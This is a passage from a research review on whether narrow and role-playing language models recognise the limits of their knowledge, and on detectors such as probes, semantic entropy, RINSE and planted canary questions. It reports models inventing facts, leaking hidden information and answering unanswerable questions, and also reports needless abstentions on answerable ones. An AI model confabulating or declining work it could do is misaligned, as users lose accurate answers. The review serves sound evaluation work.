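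An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors, and nothing else. If Tom wrote four entries, an answer that omitted one or added an invented fifth would be wrong. To teach the models the task, the researchers included the questions and answers for 90% of the diarists in the training data. They used the remaining questions and answers for validation and testing.

They also trained three small models twice on data from the same 32,000 diarists, once starting from the general model's weights and once from random weights. This comparison is rare in the field. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

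| Model | Starting from a general model | Starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 91.9% | 82.2% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Flan-T5 Small, 80 million weights | 13.1% | 12.1% |

General training helped OPT, hurt Pythia and made little difference to Flan-T5, so these results don't show which of the two ways of tying a model to a corpus is better.

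Flan-T5's score can be compared with that of a model that remembered every entry perfectly but chose at random how many to recite. Such a model would be right 12.5% of the time, because the test had equal numbers of diarists with one entry, two entries and so on up to eight. When the researchers merged each diarist's entries into one document, Flan-T5 recalled them almost perfectly. It could evidently memorise the text, but it couldn't tell how much of it there was when the entries were spread across separate documents, as a real person's records usually are.

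The ability appeared at different sizes in different model families. The OPT model with 125 million weights kept improving up to the largest set of diarists, while the smallest OPT model, with 7 million weights, peaked at 4,000 diarists and then got worse. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million weights, and only with the two largest sets. Below these sizes, models tended to recall a random number of entries.

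Prato and colleagues conclude that every kind of model they tested knows how much it knows, given enough scale. This gives the first view some support, but the models learned to stop after the last entry by training on hundreds or thousands of other diarists whose entries they had also memorised. Someone building a model from a single diary has only one such example. The researchers also didn't ask about events missing from a diary, so a model that correctly stops after Tom's fourth entry might still invent his plans for Easter.

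### Teaching a character to be confused

Builders can also teach a model directly what its character shouldn't know. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, an early open model, to play each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They had GPT-3.5 expand a short profile of each character, such as a Wikipedia page, into 1,400 to 2,200 scenes with dialogue and invented details.

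Each character's training data includes fewer than 100 "protective" scenes, in which someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know and the character responds with confusion. These scenes give the model some refusals to learn from, alongside the many examples that end in an answer.

The researchers illustrate the effect by asking models playing Beethoven to write a sorting program in Python. The model trained without protective scenes answered, while the one trained with them apologised and asked what the phrase meant. GPT-3.5 also rated the trained characters as better at leaving out what they shouldn't know than two models of the same size that worked only from a description. Neither the example nor the ratings show how often the protective scenes led to a refusal.

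In another printed reply, the Beethoven model was asked about his parents and said that his mother had supported him during his early years in Vienna by working there as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues present the reply as closer to the way a real person would talk, which is true of its tone. The protective scenes had taught the model to be confused by Python, but they gave it no reason to be unsure about Beethoven's family. The other scenes were full of invented detail, so the model had plenty of practice at making things up.

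### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

A model playing a character may fail to notice that a question is beyond the character's knowledge, or it may notice and answer anyway. To distinguish these failures, Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, told general models to play 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They asked about things the characters couldn't know, such as modern inventions or people from another story. In some questions, they asked whether the character had heard of the thing. In others, they asked for a fact about it and offered four answers and an option to decline.

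| Model | Said the character didn't know of it | Declined to give the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |

Five of the six models recognised the limit far more often than they kept to it. The first column may overstate how often they recognised it, because the right answer to those questions was always "No". The two kinds of question appeared in separate conversations, so no model contradicted itself within a single conversation.

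Han and colleagues looked at questions about people and characters from outside the character's world to find out whether the models were using real knowledge or guessing. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 said the character it was playing didn't know of someone, then chose the correct fact about them. When the researchers told it to play that other person and asked a further question about them, it answered correctly in 510 of the 519 cases, so it clearly had the knowledge and had failed to hold it back.

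GPT-4o seems to have had a different problem. It declined far fewer questions than GPT-5.5 but chose the correct fact in only 60 such cases, so most of its other answers were presumably wrong. A user would have heard the character draw on general knowledge when GPT-5.5 played it, and more often give made-up information when GPT-4o did.

### When the records contain more than the person knew

Retrieval gives the model relevant text to draw on, but it doesn't fully solve this problem, because an archive often contains things its subject never knew. A published edition of someone's letters, for example, may include other people's correspondence and an editor's notes.

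Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with novels in *Staying in Character*. Their test, KBF-QA, has 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight books, and each question is addressed to a character at a certain point in the story. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them. For the other 1,944, the book gives the answer but the character couldn't know it yet, so the right choice is "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". For example, Inspector Lestrade isn't there when Sherlock Holmes works out a messenger's background at Baker Street, so a model playing Lestrade shouldn't confirm it.

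The paper's own system, ReverieMem, gives the model summaries of the scenes its character took part in, written from the character's point of view. It also has a list of facts from the book, each labelled with the characters who could know it, and the model can search only the facts its character could know. Every set-up in the table used GPT-5-mini.

| Set-up | Questions the character could answer: right | Questions it couldn't: refused |
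|---|---|---|
| Description of the character only | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Plain retrieval from the book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem, all facts searchable | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem, labels assigned at random | 30.5% | 77.2% |

Plain retrieval made the model much better at answering but much worse at refusing, because the search found answers the model should have withheld, and the model gave them. In the Minecraft test, retrieval improved refusals because the wiki lacked the answers.

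The last two rows keep the same facts and change only who may know them. With random labels, the model still refused most of the questions it should have, but it had lost access to many facts it needed and got fewer than a third of the other questions right.

ReverieMem had an advantage, though, because its labels were the same kind that Tang and colleagues used to decide which questions a character should refuse. Someone building a model from a real archive would first have to work out what the person knew and when, and would make mistakes.

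In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) put the hidden fact directly into the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a character who doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the share of replies that named the twin's fact from the share that named their own scene's fact.

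Across 11 open-weight models, this difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. As in CHARM, most of the models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could understand or hear. One reply said the character couldn't understand a word, then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36. Models that usually kept the secret could fail when the prompt was formatted differently. Changing only the layout of the scene's data raised Gemma 4 31B from 0 to 62 points. A builder who tests a personal model with one prompt format therefore can't assume the result will hold for another.

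The most reliable remedy was to leave out the hidden fact. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". In a set of scenes that also covered unseen actions and private messages, this cut the average leak from 61 points to zero, and the models still reported what their characters did know just as readily.

This works for text in a prompt, but a builder can't remove LLaMA's knowledge of Python in the same way. A model of one person will therefore usually have general knowledge that it has to learn not to use.

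### Assistants that search a user's own records

An assistant that answers questions about the user's own notes and chats has less need to withhold information, so the main problem is gaps in the records. LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' long-term memory, includes questions about things the user never mentioned, to which the assistant should reply that it doesn't know.

Tests of how well a model imitates someone from their records may leave such questions out. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models an average of 15 to 30 items from a person's history, such as posts or chat messages, and had them pick that person's real reply out of four. Some of the people were characters in novels. GPT-5 was right 71% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 76%. Recalling details from the history was among the models' weakest abilities.

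One of the four replies was always right, so this test also rewards guessing. It still shows where guesses are likely to go wrong. The models were better at matching a person's vocabulary and opinions than at recalling details, so an assistant could sound right while being wrong about what the user had said.

### Asking the person

If the person is alive, they can supply answers the model lacks. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes a model that imitates a single user and keeps training on that user's emails, chats and other text as they arrive. Several copies of the model, each fine-tuned somewhat differently, would answer the same question. If their answers differed, the program would treat the answer as uncertain, prompt the user for it, and train on the reply to avoid having to repeat the question.

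In this design, when the program admits it can't answer something, it asks the one person who can and adds the answer to the corpus. This could help with both invented facts and invented opinions. A disagreement like the one among the four answers about Dennett's view of AI would lead the program to ask. Gwern expects the questions to become fewer but never stop, and calls a model that never asks "unaligned or uncalibrated or incompetent".

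As with FiSCoRe, agreement among the copies doesn't prove that they know the answer. Copies trained on the same diary might all guess that the sister's wedding was in Lisbon, and the program then wouldn't prompt the user for the answer. Gwern plans to replace the copies that predict the user's answers worst, but that helps only with questions the program has already put to the user. If fine-tuning hasn't made a fact easy enough to recall, Gwern notes, a model will "revert to its original (often wrong) priors", meaning whatever the general model would have predicted before fine-tuning.

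Gwern suggests mixing some general text into the training so that the model keeps its general knowledge. The model is meant to do the user's work better than the user would, so it should often know things the user doesn't. This is useful in an assistant that drafts essays for a living author to approve, but it would be leakage in a model meant to show what a dead author thought, because the answers could draw on things the author didn't know.

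The proposal has no test results yet. Gwern planned a first prototype for the summer of 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing, and suggested letting readers question it while Gwern approved or corrected the answers. That would show how often the model's answers match Gwern's views. Testing whether it knows its limits would also require including questions that the writing doesn't answer and counting how often the model asked Gwern before replying.

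## Is a narrow model's ignorance easier for others to detect?

A model that has stopped admitting ignorance can still carry signs of it that others could detect. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, after which it declined to answer much less often. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and estimates whether the question is answerable. The probe still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, as did a probe trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one.

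Shi and colleagues also reset some of the weights to their original values and adjusted them to fit the rest, using 256 examples. Across five tests, the average gap between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 31 to 43 points. This fits their view that fine-tuning damages the expression of ignorance more than the information behind it. But the probes used questions with false premises, whose wording can reveal the problem, while a question about where the diarist's sister married contains no such clue.

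A builder or a program may be able to detect a model's ignorance even when the model doesn't admit it. This seems easier with a narrow model, because they can check its answers against its corpus.

### Counting the flags

In an invented example, users ask a company's assistant 1,000 questions, 200 of which its manuals don't cover. A detector catches 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800. It raises 180 + 80 = 260 flags, 69% of them correct, and misses 20 questions that the manuals don't cover. If the assistant withholds every flagged answer, users lose the answers to 80 questions that the manuals do cover.

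If the detector flagged questions more readily, it would catch more outside questions but also raise more false alarms. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Searching the corpus for support

An exact-match search needs only the corpus and the model's answer. If the diary model's answer is that the sister married in Braga, and the diary never mentions Braga, the answer probably didn't come from the diary. If the answer is Lisbon, the search returns many entries about dinners in Lisbon and none about a wedding. Requiring "sister" and "Lisbon" to appear together would remove the dinner entries, but it would also miss an entry headed "Lisbon" that reads "Ana was married this morning", because that entry uses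 the sister's name instead of the word "sister".

A similarity search, which compares meanings instead of exact words, can find that entry. But there is always a closest passage, even when none contains the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't have a page.

The closeness score cannot replace a miss as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) measured how similar faithful and invented answers were to their source texts. When used to detect invented answers, this similarity score had an AUROC of about 0.38, worse than guessing, because both kinds of answer used much the same words.

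A relevant passage can also lack the answer, as the wiki's list of horse armor did, so simple word-matching detects some types of outside question better than others. On SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993. It scored 0.573, close to guessing, against unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage. A Minecraft assistant could therefore detect the question about Colin Kaepernick with very little computation, but the one about copper horse armor is much harder to detect.

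### Judging the evidence before the model answers

Chen and colleagues built a detector called RINSE that reads the question and the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. It puts three scores on a common scale, corrects them for the number of passages, and adds them up. The first score measures whether some passage covers each part of the question. The second comes from a small model trained to pick out an answer or indicate that there is none. The third comes from a language model with 1.5 billion weights that reads the best five passages together. RINSE checks whether that model's hidden state resembles its hidden states when the evidence is sufficient.

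The test measured how often RINSE scored sufficient evidence higher than the insufficient evidence paired with it. GPT-6 Luna, a much larger model, was also asked whether the evidence was sufficient.

| Test | What makes the evidence insufficient | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A related question the passage doesn't answer | 0.684 | 0.799 |
| Fresh Wikipedia | A question the passage doesn't answer | 0.973 | 0.864 |
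| HotpotQA | A distractor replaces a needed passage | 0.853 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | A distractor replaces a needed passage | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| NeoQA (invented news) | A needed passage is missing | 0.773 | 0.676 |
| IIRC | Each question has its own set of passages | 0.926 | 0.813 |

RINSE had the higher average, 0.837 to 0.784, but GPT-6 Luna could answer only yes or no. It gave both sides the same answer in 26–57% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half. RINSE's high score on IIRC is also due in large part to the test, since counting the passages alone scored 0.891. When both sides had the same number of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna 0.774. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, whose questions are the most like the one about copper horse armor.

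Chen and colleagues also used RINSE to decide whether 12 models, with up to 32 billion weights, should answer. The models already had an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. With RINSE, the share of questions they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. In the invented example, that would prevent about 25 answers to outside questions, but also about 62 answers to inside ones.

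RINSE judges only the passages it receives, so it can't distinguish a gap in the corpus from a search that missed the right page. However, a builder with a bounded corpus can search again more thoroughly.

### Comparing the answer with its source

Other detectors judge whether the source text supports a finished answer. They need the text and a second model, but not the weights of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of this second model, called an observer. Each probe works with only one observer, and the threshold for flagging an answer needs adjusting when the material changes.

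A narrow corpus can make an off-the-shelf detector much worse if its language is unusual. Chundru and Biswas trained one on general questions, summaries and dialogue, where it reached an AUROC of 0.977. On biomedical claims it scored 0.515, because it labelled nearly all of them as invented. A model trained from the start on biomedical papers and then fine-tuned on 484 labelled claims reached 0.808. (The test had only 106 claims, and the false ones contradicted their source, so it didn't cover claims on which the source was silent.)

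The builder of a narrow model has the text needed for this kind of adaptation. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the observer on correct text from the target material, without new labels for invented claims, raised a probe's F1 score from 0.75 to 0.89. F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. The target material consisted of short texts with logical contradictions, which are probably easier to detect than a plausible invented claim, such as a wedding in Lisbon.

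### Whether repeated answers agree

A builder who has no suitable text to compare an answer with may still be able to detect ignorance from the model's own uncertainty. One measure is surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. Researchers measured it for descriptions of events when they tested historical models. But surprisal mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing, because the model splits the probability of one answer between wordings such as "Lisbon" and "It was in Lisbon".

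*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Like FiSCoRe, the method samples several answers and groups them by meaning. The semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If the diary model names Lisbon four times, Porto three times and Braga three times, the entropy is about 1.09, using natural logarithms. If all ten answers are Lisbon, it is 0.

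Semantic entropy requires several answers per question but no corpus, so bounding the corpus doesn't directly help it. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary wrong answers, which change from one attempt to the next, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often every sampled answer had the same meaning among questions with a wrong answer, and found rates from 39% on one dataset to 99% on financial summaries. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77–0.92 for probes.

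A narrow model may be especially prone to consistent mistakes. Pletenev and colleagues' model, which answered "Alençon" to thousands of questions, might well have repeated it if asked again. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes training a model to vary its answers more, so that its uncertainty shows. This training mostly preserved accuracy, though two of the three methods lowered it on TriviaQA.

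### Signs of familiarity inside the model

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a few features from a large dictionary. They first asked the model about players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

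Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One "known" feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and its "unknown" counterpart responded to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff.

These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also refuse questions about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, refusals fell sharply. They had found the features in the version without chat training, so chat training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

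A narrow model can recognise a name even when its corpus lacks the fact being asked about. A fine-tuned Minecraft model would presumably still recognise Kaepernick from its earlier training. A diary model would recognise the sister after reading about her many times, even though the diary never mentions her wedding. A model trained from scratch on the diary alone should not recognise Kaepernick, but it would still recognise the sister.

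In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask why models answer despite such signals. Just before a model writes its first token, they calculate a margin by taking the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracting the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Across ten general models and three question sets, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (average AUROC 0.811), but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

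Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of the models' internal parts, typically about 5%. The parts that push a model towards answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push it towards abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small network trained to read these parts made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than the margin alone, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Semantic entropy did poorly on the same tests, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60 across models.

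Both methods need access to a model's internals, and Nguyen and colleagues' network also needs labelled examples. A bounded corpus makes those examples easier to label, because the builder can check which questions the corpus answers.

### Whether the signals survive fine-tuning

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well detectors separate wrong answers from right ones before and after fine-tuning three models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B before and after training with LoRA.

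| Detector | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Average uncertainty per token | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

Semantic entropy improved in all three models, and also with full fine-tuning. Probes gave mixed results and got worse on NQ-Open with every model. Hu and colleagues link the improvement in semantic entropy to more uniform answers, since the fine-tuned models' replies varied less in length. Prompting the original Llama for short answers did not produce the same gain on NQ-Open or TriviaQA.

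This is encouraging for someone who wants to catch a fine-tuned model's mistakes about its own subject. But Hu and colleagues trained and tested each model on questions from the same broad public set, and all the questions had answers. The results therefore don't show what happens when a model trained on a diary receives a question the diary doesn't cover.

Nobody seems to have tested semantic entropy, Ferrando and colleagues' features or the commit-abstain circuit on that case. Shi and colleagues' probes come closest, although HotpotQA covers far more than one person's diary. There is also some reason to doubt the familiarity features. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" features reduce a model's attention to a name, and Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts reduces it too. After such training, low attention to a name might no longer indicate that it is unfamiliar.

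### Planting questions with no answer

A builder who knows what a corpus lacks can ask about it and count how often the model answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls such questions canaries. The researchers gave three commercial retrieval products the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer to their question, so they used those questions as canaries. They asked every question three times, for a total of 54 canary trials per product.

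| Product | Canary trials answered | True answers among those | Accuracy when answering, all questions | Declined, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 | 6 | 97.5% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 | 6 | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 | 33 | 97.0% | 0.2% |

All three products were right about equally often, but the canaries showed that Gemini answered almost regardless of what the documents contained.

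Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They disclose this, published their logs, and had models from three developers grade the answers without being told which product wrote them. OpenAI ranks first under their own scoring rule. The difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI on the canaries is three questions against four, which is too small to mean anything. CustomGPT.ai also declined nearly 10% of the questions whose answers were in its documents.

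The difference between Gemini and the others is much too large to be chance, but it applies to only one configuration, Gemini 3 Flash with the least reasoning available. Gemini and OpenAI were both instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai was not, because of an oversight.

Canaries benefit more directly from a bounded corpus than the other methods do, because they depend on knowing what the corpus lacks. But they measure how a product behaves in general and can't flag a particular answer to a user. Their usefulness is also limited by the builder's choice of questions.

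### Does a known boundary make detection simple?

A corpus can imply answers that no single passage states, and these are much harder to list than the passages themselves. If the diary says that Ana married on the day of the flood, and another entry says the flood hit Lisbon while she was there, "Lisbon" is a sound answer to where she married. A detector that checks one passage at a time would flag it. Fischer and colleagues used a checker of this kind on MuninAI, their research assistant. It found support for only 54–63% of the claims made with the two Qwen models, although about 87% of their final answers were right. The researchers say that the unsupported claims are typically syntheses of several passages and that the assistant invented no citations. But a real citation can accompany a bad inference, so this doesn't prove that each claim follows from the papers.

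General knowledge causes a different problem, because it lets a model answer correctly without support from the corpus. Across the three products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested, 45 of the 74 answers to canaries were true. A detector that looks for errors should let these through, while one that looks for support in the corpus should flag them. Signals from the model don't help distinguish these answers from ones based on the corpus. If a Minecraft assistant names Kaepernick's team correctly ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a fact from the wiki.

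Do Rosario and colleagues expect the model to be just as ready to answer questions about private documents, and to invent its answers because it has no true ones to recall. They didn't test this, but Chen and colleagues' invented news stories are a similar case. On those stories, semantic entropy and three other methods that rely on a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than guessing, whereas RINSE scored 0.773. Having a corpus to check probably helps most with material that the general model has never seen.

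The builder may also be the only one who knows what the corpus covers. People often ask a company's assistant a question because they don't know what the manuals say, so they can't tell whether an answer goes beyond the manuals. Citations don't help much, since 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to questions that its documents covered came with sources. A user would have to read the source to check the answer, which removes much of the reason for asking.

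How reliable a flag is also depends on what users know. Suppose new employees asked the 1,000 questions in the earlier example, and experienced employees ask another 1,000, of which only 20 are outside the manuals. The same detector would catch 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980, so only 16% of its flags would be right, compared with 69% for the new employees. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that a threshold tuned on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions won't carry over directly to real use. The builder can list what the manuals contain beforehand, but can't tell how many questions will fall outside them until users start asking.
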